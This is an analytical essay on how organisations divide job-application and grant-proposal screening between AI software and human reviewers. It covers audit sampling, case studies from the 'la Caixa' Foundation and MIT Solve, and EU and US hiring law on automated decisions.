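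Green claims that a human reviewer should not count as a safeguard until someone has shown that the review works. A stronger reply to him is that removing the reviewer would not improve the algorithm, and an applicant whose CV the software has garbled is better off with a hurried recruiter than with nobody. This is true, but it is compatible with Green's claim, because he is not proposing unsupervised algorithms. An employer that accepts his claim may keep its reviewers, but it can't use them to justify buying software it has never tested.

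### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failures despite having had little control, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. Hallsworth notes that a critical valve there was stuck open while its indicator showed it closed.

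The recruiter with 500 rejections and an hour is in a comparable position. If the AI has wrongly excluded older applicants, the records will show that she approved each rejection. She did not choose the software, set the cut-off or decide that an hour was enough. She may even accept the blame. The recruiter who moved an AI agent's choices on to interview "almost blindly" told Surati and colleagues that she also felt in control because she was "still the responsible one". She had treated her responsibility for the decisions as proof that she could change them, though a person can be responsible for a decision without being able to change it.

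Defenders of human review have a good answer to part of this. Applicants can put questions to a named reviewer, and a reviewer who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to take care over it. If nobody's name is on the rejection, the organisation can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame how the organisation used the product. On this view, the remedy for a moral crumple zone is to give the reviewer real control rather than to remove her.

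Where the employer won't pay for that control, each person should be responsible for the decisions they made. The recruiter can answer for the files she had time to read. The manager who gave her an hour to review 500 files, and whoever chose the software and set its cut-off, should answer for the rest.

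## Which decisions humans should keep

An organisation that cannot have people check everything has to choose what they check. There are four reasons for keeping a person involved, and they apply to different stages, so a promise that people stay in control doesn't help it choose.

### Four reasons for keeping a person

The most common reason to keep a decision with a human is accuracy. If a recruiter judges some applications better than the software does, she should read those. Which ones they are is a factual question, and the answer will change as software improves. In Ghana, GPT-4 seems to have graded the essays better than the evaluators did, so accuracy was a reason to leave the grading to the software.

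Another reason is that somebody has to take responsibility for value judgements, even if the AI is perfect. For example, a hospital must decide whether to count two years spent caring for a father against an applicant, and whether losing one good analyst is worse than interviewing five weak ones. Accuracy tests can't answer such questions, because the answers determine what counts as correct in the tests. The hospital makes these choices before anyone applies, when it writes its criteria and sets its cut-off, and makes more of them at the end, when it picks between two people who would be good at different parts of the job.

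Some people also think that employers owe it to every applicant, as a matter of respect, to have a person read their application. This applies mainly to rejections, and to the weakest applications as much as the strongest. Acting on this reason therefore takes more staff time than acting on any of the others. It also leaves recruiters less time to improve accuracy, which they would do by skipping the hopeless applications and reading the uncertain ones.

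Finally, an applicant may want to tell somebody that the software misread her application. Appeals should be heard by a person who can change the result, and that person is needed only when a rejected applicant objects.

### The case for a right to a human decision

Respect and the ability to appeal are often combined in the claim that people have a right to a human decision. European data protection law contains a version of this right. The case for it goes roughly like this:

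1. A rejection can change the course of someone's life, so she is entitled to put her side and to receive reasons.
2. Software judges her by what happened to people with similar applications. A person can consider her own circumstances, and can make an exception that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.
3. A person can answer for the decision, and software cannot.

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He writes about decisions by the state, but much of his argument also applies to employers and charities. He considers people's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the worry that machine decisions are badly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual, and wider harms to society, and concludes that none of these justifies such a right. He argues that other measures deal better with inaccurate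 or poorly reasoned decisions, and that putting a person in charge does not remove the power that algorithmic tools give their owners. He tentatively suggests that people have a better claim to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

A right to a human decision does little for applicants' dignity if it guarantees only ordinary screening. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds on a CV doesn't hear the applicant's side, and she also judges applicants by their resemblance to people she has met. The applicant then gets a standard message.

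But Huq's alternative is hard to deliver in screening. When a score is calibrated, about 10% of the applications it rates as having a 10% chance of being good are good. An organisation that never looks at the applications it rejects can't check this, and neither can the applicants.

His objection is stronger against a right to have a person make the first decision than against a right to have a person reconsider it. If a hospital rejects 400 applicants, spending five minutes reading each application takes 33 hours. If 5% of them appeal and each appeal takes 10 minutes, the appeals take a little over three hours. The person who hears an appeal also has something specific to examine, unlike a recruiter approving a list of rejections.

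Appeals have weaknesses too. Confident people are more likely to appeal, and they are not necessarily the ones the software misjudged. The pharmacy analyst can't point out that PostgreSQL uses SQL unless the hospital tells her that SQL was the problem. An LLM can also write an appeal in a minute, so most rejected applicants might appeal if it takes no effort. A hospital could ask each applicant to name the criterion the software got wrong and the line in the application that shows it.

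### Eleven decision points

The table follows the order in which the decisions usually arise.

| Decision | What AI can do | What a person must be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and weights | Draft a rubric and try it on old applications | Any criterion or weight |
| Cut-offs | Show how many applications fall below each possible cut-off | The cut-off, including after the results are in |
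| Eligibility | Check dates, documents and qualifications | A misread fact, or a rule that should have an exception |
| Clear rejections | Flag them | Any single rejection, without having to justify it |
| Borderline cases | Find the relevant passages | The outcome |
| Unusual applications | Measure how far each one differs from earlier ones | Whether the software's score counts at all |
| Final choice | Assemble the evidence and check for gaps | The choice and the grounds for it |
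| Feedback | Draft a message from reviewers' notes | Every sentence |
| Appeal | Collect the file and the relevant criterion | The original decision |
| Audit of rejected applications | Draw the sample | The verdict on each application |
| Suspending the tool | Warn staff when the figures change | Whether the tool runs |

There is a strong case for people choosing the criteria and their weights, though it rests on responsibility rather than on any experiment. But changing the written criteria doesn't always change how the software works. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025 gave 30% of the score to the quality of the project, including its potential to produce groundbreaking results, and 25% to the project's leader and team. The foundation could change those weights quickly, but its models would work as before because they learned from scores that reviewers gave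 under earlier rules. In *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (2024), Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, who are foundation staff and contractors, write that the criteria have to stay stable for the models to learn properly. The software therefore gives the foundation a reason not to change its criteria. An LLM with a rubric doesn't have this drawback, since staff can edit the rubric.

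There is good evidence that cut-offs matter a great deal. In Ghana, GPT-4 hired more people mostly because it graded generously and so rejected fewer applicants. When the "la Caixa" Foundation tested its three models on 546 proposals in 2022, all three flagged 116 of them, at least two flagged 160, and at least one flagged 216. Software can count how many proposals each rule would flag, but a person has to decide how many good ones it is worth losing to save reviewers' time.

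**Eligibility.** AI seems well suited to checking eligibility, provided that staff limit it to facts. Wagh and Hanna's *The Future of Grant-Making* found GPT-4 most reliable at judging basic eligibility and whether an application matched the funder's priorities. But MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that when people later checked the software's reasons for failing applications, some of the most common mistakes concerned how well the idea fitted the challenge. Deciding whether an idea fits a health challenge is partly a judgement, unlike checking whether the applicant is based in Kenya. The "la Caixa" Foundation calls its AI stage "content eligibility", though the models predict how reviewers would score the proposal.

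**Clear rejections and borderline cases.** Experience with checking every clear rejection is mixed, and the two designs described below take opposite approaches. Technopolis Group points out that the decisive choices in competitive funding often fall in the middle of the distribution, which is a reason for people to spend their time on borderline cases. Expert reviewers often disagree with each other, though, so they may not choose well, and some funders prefer a partial lottery for these cases.

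**Unusual applications.** Only a few cases support sending unusual applications to people, but they are consistent. In the 2022 trial, the reviewers would have rejected two winning proposals, both very different from what normally succeeds in the call. The models had flagged only one of them, so involving a person is not enough. The reviewers asked for guidelines that put much more emphasis on recognising unusual work.

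**Final choice.** Accuracy gives little reason to keep this decision human. In the foundation's 2020 round, finalists moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the remote reviewers' ranking and the interview panel's. Two unrelated rankings of 12 proposals would differ by almost as much, 3.97 places on average. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite the movement as a sign of how much the interviews matter. The interviews may have revealed a lot, but the finalists may also have been so close in quality that both rankings were mostly noise. Responsibility is a better reason to keep the decision human, because the funder is choosing what kind of research should exist.

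People should keep writing feedback to applicants for now, unless the AI works from their own notes. When MIT Solve's staff agreed with the software that an application should fail, they still judged at least one of the reasons it selected wrong in 53% of cases. Its written rationales were better, with 63% clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, but using them would still leave more than a third of rejected applicants with a poor explanation. MIT Solve has decided not to use them in feedback yet. In a call for healthcare research, the "la Caixa" Foundation gives AI the easier task of pointing out possible errors and inconsistencies in a reviewer's report, and the reviewer decides whether to change anything.

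**Appeal.** No screening experiment has measured how many mistakes appeals correct, so the case for them rests on argument. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call the lack of appeals their major concern about the foundation's system, because the reviewers read only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the models. The rules for the 2025 round, published after that account was written, still allowed no appeal. However, the foundation plans to explain the models' outputs better and give the public access to the algorithm, according to Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025), in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*.

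**Audit and suspension.** The statistical case for auditing rejected applications is very strong because an audit is the only direct way to count false rejections. The decision to suspend the tool should depend on the audit's findings and on reviewers' complaints. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues want reviewers to be able to report that they are restoring a disproportionate number of proposals. The "la Caixa" reviewers restored 26% of flagged proposals in the 2022 trial and 36% in 2023. The models may have got worse or the reviewers may have become more cautious, and without a limit on the restoration rate agreed beforehand, it is easy to assume the second. An organisation also can't suspend a tool if it has already cut the staff who would read the applications instead.

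### Two working designs

The "la Caixa" Foundation and MIT Solve have divided the work in almost opposite ways:

| | "la Caixa" Foundation | MIT Solve |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rejections | Two experts check each one | The software decides |
| Uncertain cases | Go to full peer review | Staff decide |
| Clear passes | Go to full peer review | The software decides, then reviewers score them |

At the "la Caixa" Foundation, three language models trained on biomedical text each sort a proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. The foundation flags the proposal only if all three independently place it in the bottom class, which in 2023 meant an expected score below 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 8. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then read each flagged proposal, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes on to peer review.

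If each reviewer would recognise a good proposal 60% of the time, and their judgements were independent, the chance that at least one would recognise it is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. Under the foundation's rule, one is enough to restore the proposal. If both had to agree, the chance would be only 36%. The rule suits the foundation's view that losing a good proposal is much worse than reviewing a weak one. But the judgements are not fully independent, since both reviewers know that the models have flagged most of what they are reading.

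Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a summary of a news report, puts the number of proposals flagged in the 2025 round at 122 out of 714. The reviewers reinstated 46 and rejected 76. The foundation's own figures fit this: CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* for 2025 lists 714 proposals submitted and 638 evaluated, a difference of 76. That confirms the number that dropped out, but not how many the models flagged or the reviewers reinstated. The corresponding figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the foundation's staff:

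| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Restored | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 (partly confirmed) | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

None of the 65 proposals restored in the first two rounds won funding, and only one reached the interviews. At the call's usual success rates, 65 average proposals would have included about four winners, so this is good evidence that the models flag weak proposals. But the human check had not yet restored any proposal that went on to win, and in the trial both reviewers approved the rejection of an eventual winner. The trial reviewers also read 13 proposals that none of the models had flagged, and rejected one that went on to win. That is a small sample, but it suggests that a quick reading by an expert is not a reliable safeguard, especially when the models have already flagged most of the proposals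 the expert reads.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that the foundation would save no time if it hid which proposals the models had flagged, because reviewers would have to fully evaluate each one instead of just looking for a reason to doubt the rejection.

The saving is modest even now. If two people read each of 122 flagged proposals, that makes 244 short readings. Rejecting 76 proposals avoids 228 to 304 full reviews, at three or four per proposal. The system therefore saves labour only to the extent that short readings are quicker than full reviews, and some of the foundation's evaluators doubted that it was worthwhile for a programme of this size.

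MIT Solve's tool estimates each application's probability of passing the first screening. Staff decide only on applications with middling probabilities, which are marked "to review". They rejected 59–73% of these, depending on the challenge. About 3% of the group became semifinalists, and fewer than 1% became finalists or winners. MIT Solve concludes that it could let the tool reject more of them.

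Staff audited 80 of the software's pass or fail decisions that nobody had reviewed, and agreed with 70. In eight of the 10 disagreements, the software had passed an application that people would have failed, which is the less harmful error. It had failed the other two, which people had passed. After a second look, staff agreed with the software on one and decided that the other deserved to pass but would not have become a semifinalist.

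One false rejection means little without the total number of rejections in the audit, which MIT Solve does not give. If half of the 80 were rejections, the false rejection rate in the audit would be 2.5%, and the true rate could be as high as about 13%. The audit also measures only whether staff agreed with the software, not which ventures would have succeeded.

Each design has a weakness that the other handles better. If the software confidently misjudged an unusual application, two people at the "la Caixa" Foundation would still see it, but nobody at MIT Solve would unless the audit happened to include it. If the software was unsure about a mediocre application, MIT Solve's staff would spend a few minutes on it, whereas the "la Caixa" Foundation would pay for three or four expert reviews.

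### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

MIT Solve's division resembles a result in economics. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ask which cases an organisation should automate when every case needs a yes or a no. Let $x$ be the AI's estimate of the probability that the right answer is yes, and let $V(x)$ be how often people get such a case right after seeing that estimate. Following the AI is right with a probability of $x$ if it says yes and $1-x$ if it says no. So the organisation should

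$$\text{automate if } \max(x,\ 1-x) > V(x)$$

and give the case to a person otherwise.

People sometimes do worse than the AI under this rule, although perfectly rational people never would, because they could always adopt its answer. Agarwal and colleagues had about 1,500 Americans judge whether statements were true, with GPT-4o's probability beside each one. When the AI gave a probability of 81%, people were right about 79% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by copying it. When it gave 50%, which favored neither answer, people were right 62% of the time. People and the AI were equally accurate at 33% and 69%, and people were more accurate between those points.

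| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest with its estimate | 75.1% |

In a second experiment, accuracies were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. The researchers found that people did worse than the AI mainly because they trusted their own information too much, not because they distrusted the AI. People also made less effort when the AI was more confident, spending about 40% less time on cases where it was certain than on cases where it gave a 50% probability.

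Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added only 0.3 points. If this holds in screening, a recruiter could read borderline applications without seeing the software's score and lose almost nothing. The score then could not sway her judgement as it swayed MIT Solve's screeners.

The best division of work between people and AI also depends on the AI model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best policy still sends some statements to people but is only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Similarly, an employer that has people decide borderline cases only to improve accuracy may one day have no reason to continue.

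Sending people only the cases the software is least sure about works if its scores are calibrated. Suppose a hospital's software gives 300 applicants a 5% chance of being good, and the hospital rejects them all automatically. If the scores are calibrated, it rejects 15 good applicants. If 20% of them are good, it rejects 60, and it never finds out because it never meets them. When the software is most confident about the applications it judges least accurately, the rule sends the wrong cases to people.

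Agarwal and colleagues regard calibration as a fairly weak requirement, because an organisation can correct the scores if it knows the right answers for a sample of cases. They did this with about 42,000 statements that other people had already labelled true or false. An employer has no comparable sample, because it knows how its employees turned out but not how the people it rejected would have done. An LLM's statement that it is "90% sure" can't replace that evidence.

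Calibrated scores can still be too low for a particular group. Suppose 100 applicants each get a 10% chance of being good, and 10 of them are, so the scores are calibrated overall. Five of the good applicants are among the 90 with ordinary careers, and the other five are among the 10 with unusual careers. The rule rejects all 10 applicants with unusual careers, even though half of them deserve to advance. The hospital would have to check calibration separately for people with unusual careers, as it would for women or older applicants.

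The basic rule makes two further assumptions that fit screening badly. It counts both kinds of error equally, though the researchers allow for other aims. If losing a good applicant is five times as bad as interviewing a weak one, the hospital should automatically reject an applicant only when the chance that they are good, $x$, is below one in six ($5x < 1-x$). The rule also treats each case separately, but applicants compete for a fixed number of places, so whether someone should advance depends on who else applied.

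### Sixty hours for 1,000 applications

Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 applications for several analyst posts and has 60 staff hours for screening. It has already agreed its criteria, and an LLM has scored every application against them. The software sorts them into four groups:

1. The 100 with the highest scores go straight to interview, where people will notice the weak ones.
2. The next 150 are borderline.
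3. The 50 that differ most from earlier applications go to a person whatever their scores.
4. The other 700 are provisional rejections.

The hospital could divide its hours like this:

| Task | Applications | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases | 150 | 9 | 22.5 |
| Unusual applications | 50 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Random sample of rejections | 120 | 9 | 18 |
| Appeals | 40 | 12 | 8 |
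| Second readings, and deciding whether to keep using the tool | | | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **60** |

Staff should read the first three groups as one shuffled pile, without the software's scores. If they know that an application comes from the rejected group, they will probably expect it to be weak.

Suppose they find three people among the 120 sampled rejections who should have advanced. The estimated number of false rejections among all 700 is

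$$\hat{F} = 700 \times \frac{3}{120} = 17.5$$

or about 18 people. Three is a small number, so the estimate is rough. Working out which totals could plausibly have produced three finds in a sample of this size gives a 95% range of 5 to 47. If the sample had contained no good applicants at all, there could still have been about 15 among the 700.

The 2.5% rate is a share of all rejections, most of which were correct, so the share of good applicants lost can be much higher. If the hospital advanced 80 good applicants, the 18 it lost are 18% of all the good ones, with a range of 6% to 37%. Halving the width of the range would take a sample of about 300 applications, which at nine minutes each would use 45 of the 60 hours. Combining rounds would take less reading per round. Three rounds with the same result would narrow the range to roughly 9 to 32 false rejections per round, as long as the hospital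 had not changed the software, the criteria or the kind of job between rounds.

Readers' mistakes can easily make the estimate too high or too low. If readers wrongly approve 2% of weak applications, they will count about two people in the sample as good even when the software has made no errors. A second person should therefore read every application they approve. Readers who are tired or rushed are more likely to overlook good applicants, which lowers the estimate.

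The hospital should interview every good applicant it finds through the sample or an appeal. But it should leave successful appeals out of the estimate, because applicants choose whether to appeal, so the 40 who do are not a random selection of the 700. The figure of 40 is a guess. If 300 appeals arrive, the hospital will have to take hours from somewhere else or limit appeals to specific errors of fact.

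A serious alternative to this plan is to use no AI and have staff spend the 60 hours reading all 1,000 applications for 3.6 minutes each. This would satisfy people who think every applicant deserves a reader, and no experiment has shown that the plan above would lead to better choices. To compare the two, the hospital could have other staff skim the 120 sampled rejections and some of the applications it advanced, for 3.6 minutes each, and check their choices against those of the careful readers. This would take a few more hours in the first year and would show how many good applicants staff miss when they skim.

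Before it sees any results, the hospital should also decide how many false rejections would make it stop using the tool. If it sets the limit at 40, finding seven in the sample would be enough for the estimate to reach it. The true number might still be well below 40, so the hospital would sometimes suspend a tool that was good enough. A lower limit would make that happen more often, and a higher one would leave a bad tool running for longer. Which mistake is worse depends on what the hospital thinks it owes the people it turns away, so a named person should set the limit and answer for it.

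## Hiring law on automated screening and liability

The law limits how employers can divide hiring work between people and software. European law restricts decisions that software takes alone, several American states and New York City require notices or audits, and ordinary discrimination law applies whatever method an employer uses. Much of this is new or unsettled. As of December 2026, the EU's main duties for recruitment software do not yet apply, and Colorado's start on 1 January 2027. In the two American lawsuits that matter most to vendors, courts have made procedural rulings but have not found that anyone broke the law.

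### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job applicant can count as such a decision, since the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

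There are three exceptions. An employer may let software make the decision if this is necessary to enter into a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must let applicants give their view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

Consent rarely helps employers, because applicants must give it freely but may fear rejection if they refuse. The contract exception is more useful. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines, finalised in 2018, give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The hospital with 500 applications would find it harder to argue that it needs software, since a recruiter could read them all in 42 hours.

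The same guidelines rule out token review. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider the relevant data. If a recruiter approved 500 proposed rejections in an hour, Article 22 would probably still apply to the hospital.

The EU Court of Justice widened the meaning of "decision" in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise lack protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 by not making the final decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

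In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

### A ranked list of which the recruiter opens 50

Suppose the hospital's software ranks 500 applicants, with the pharmacy analyst 400th, and the recruiter opens only the top 50 applications. The software has not decided alone on those 50, because a person reads each application and can disagree with the ranking. Nobody considers anything about the other 450, including the analyst, except their place on the list.

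The software's sorting determined which files went unread, although the hospital could say that the software only sorted the list. For the analyst, the recruiter relied on the ranking at least as heavily as any lender relies on a credit score.

Article 22 applies directly to a hospital that runs its own tool, because the hospital both produces the ranking and acts on it, so the whole decision belongs to the hospital. This holds even though the hospital could correctly point out that the gap that worried the Court does not arise, since SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, whereas the hospital can explain its own ranking.

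The analyst therefore seems to have the better argument, although it extends a ruling about credit to a different kind of decision, and a court might disagree. If she is right, the hospital doesn't have to open all 500 files, but it must qualify for one of the exceptions, tell applicants that software ranks them, and give anyone who objects access to a person who can reconsider the decision. That is close to the appeals system described earlier.

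In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would list the cases in which software may decide alone, and an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A recruiter's ability to read all 500 applications would then no longer count against the hospital. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in 2026, and it would take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

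Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Employers no longer need to fit one of the three exceptions to take such decisions, but they must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A British hospital could therefore reject the analyst by ranking alone if it offered her these safeguards, but it would need explicit consent or a specific legal basis if the software had used a mention of depression in her CV.

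### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which means that companies may sell and use it if they meet certain duties. The Act does not ban automated hiring decisions. The restriction on letting software decide alone comes from the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

The AI Act bans a few practices that recruiters might want to use. Since February 2025, employers may not use AI to infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job candidates. An AI interviewer that marks candidates down for sounding nervous is therefore a much bigger legal risk than one that scores their answers.

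Most of the Act's high-risk duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor. It has to manage risks, check its training data for bias, test accuracy, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and give customers instructions. It also has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

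The employer must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses high-risk AI to make or help make decisions about them. A public hospital would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the tool. Rejected applicants can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

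None of this requires a person to check every application. The Act requires two people to separately confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. An employer could comply by having trained staff monitor samples and intervene when something goes wrong, as long as it also complied with Article 22.

An exemption from the high-risk category covers software that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into one format. It doesn't cover tools that profile people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their performance at work, so ranking software will nearly always be high-risk.

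These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, an EU employer can lawfully use a screening tool that has not gone through the Act's checks, but the GDPR and anti-discrimination law still apply.

### City and state rules in the United States

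The United States has no federal law specifically on AI hiring. The main local rules differ in what they require and in who can enforce them:

| Rule | Applies from | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice | City fines |
| California, employment regulations | October 2025 | No unlawful discrimination through software, records for four years | State agency and private suits |
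| Illinois, Human Rights Act | January 2026 | No AI with a discriminatory effect, notice | State agency and private suits |
| California, privacy regulations | January 2027 | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal in some cases | State agencies |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | January 2027 | Notice, explanation after a rejection, correction, human review | Attorney general |

New York City's law covers software that substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so the law applies only if the employer relies on the score alone, weighs it more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An auditor calculates adverse impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The employer must publish the ratios but can keep using a tool with bad ratios.

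California has two sets of rules. Its employment regulations apply ordinary discrimination law to software that makes hiring decisions or helps people make them. An employer's efforts to test for bias can count in its favour, depending on how good and how recent they were and what it did about the results. The regulations also define an employer's "agent" to include someone who screens applicants on its behalf with automated software, which can include vendors.

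The privacy regulations cover fewer employers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they usually do not apply to a business with less than about $28 million in annual revenue unless it handles a great deal of personal data. For the regulations to apply, the software must also "substantially replace" human decision-making. It does not do so if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Applicants can normally opt out or appeal to a person, unless the tool only assesses ability to do the job and works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that has tested its tool's validity is therefore in a better position to rely on this exception.

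Illinois made it a civil rights violation in 2026 to use AI that discriminates in recruitment or hiring, even if the employer did not intend it to. The law also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to disclose that they use AI. An older Illinois law requires consent before AI analyses a video interview.

### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. Davis Polk (2026) notes that its replacement, signed in May 2026, drops the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. The new law relies mainly on telling people about decisions after they are made.

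Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software's output "materially influences" a decision about employment or another listed subject. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, if they produce no score or inference that influences the outcome. It exempts hospitals and other health-care bodies from most of its duties, but not when they hire people.

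Adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt an employer from Colorado's AI law. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the law has "no categorical human-review exception". Article 22 of the EU's GDPR and California's privacy regulations are weaker on this point because an employer can escape most of its duties by adding a reviewer, which gives it a reason to add a token one.

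The October draft of the state's detailed rules covers almost exactly this situation, in which the recruiter opens only the top 50 applications on a ranked list. If an output screens what the decision-maker sees and the decision is consistent with it, the output counts as a material influence unless the employer proves otherwise, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The analyst's rank kept her application from the recruiter, and the hospital rejected her, so the hospital would have to show that the ranking hardly mattered. That would be difficult because nobody opened her file. The same rule applies to a list that sorts people from strongest to weakest without scoring them, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

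After a rejection, the process would work like this:

1. Within 30 days, the hospital tells the analyst what it decided, what part the software played, and what her rights are.
2. She can ask which system the hospital used and where its data came from, and correct factual errors. She cannot demand a correction of the score itself.
3. She can ask for "meaningful human review", which the hospital must provide if it is "commercially reasonable".

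The conditions in the statute's definition of this review resemble those that the experiments on human reviewers suggest. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision, and information about the software's limits and the main factors behind its output. She must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the software's answer. But the definition doesn't mention time for the review.

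Under the October draft, the hospital would have 45 days to finish a review. Even if the analyst asked for one on the day she received her notice, the result could arrive 75 days after her rejection, when somebody else might already have the job. The hospital could also refuse if a review was not commercially reasonable, which depends on factors such as its cost, the employer's size and the harm to the applicant. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable only when someone has lost a basic need such as food or shelter.

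Lawyers also disagree about whether the draft requires a notice to give the principal reasons for a rejection. National Law Review reports that it does. Mondaq reports that the draft dropped this as a separate requirement and kept the phrase only in some examples. Without the reasons, a rejected applicant may not know what to contest.

In November, Colorado adopted final rules that set out when companies can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. But the state may not be able to enforce the law when it takes effect. The AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court and had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to seek an order blocking it. The attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).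 The law still applies to decisions made from 1 January, so employers that wait for the ruling before complying are taking a risk.

### Whether employers comply

New York City's law has had poor results in practice. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants.

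The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some presumably used no AI, and others may have decided that their software did not "substantially assist" anyone. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. An employer with a bad adverse impact ratio also has a reason to conclude that it is exempt, because publishing the ratio could help applicants sue.

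The city has done little to check whether companies comply with the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces it. The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in about two years, but few applicants will complain about software they don't know an employer used. It had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

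*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives a maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted a year could cost more than $500,000. But an employer that expects nobody to check would expect to pay close to nothing.

Colorado may have a similar problem. Colorado General Assembly records show that the state appropriated $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need two-fifths of one extra full-time employee. That person's work would cover lending, housing, insurance and education as well as hiring. Employers normally get 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general also plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", as quoted in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making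 Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber objects that the statement does not bind the state and leaves businesses unsure what to expect.

Applicants can't make up for this themselves, because the Act gives them no new right to sue. They can still sue for discrimination under older laws, and the notices may help them by revealing that an employer used AI.

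### How an employer or a vendor becomes liable

Buying software does not relieve an American employer of responsibility for discrimination. Under Title VII, the main federal law on discrimination at work, applicants can challenge a practice even if nobody intended to discriminate. This is called disparate impact, and such a case has three steps:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice disadvantages a group protected by the law, for example through a low adverse impact ratio.
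2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it does, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its purpose with less discriminatory effect.

The hospital would struggle at the second step if it had never tested whether its software's scores predict good work as an analyst. The separate federal law on age discrimination gives employers an easier defence, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

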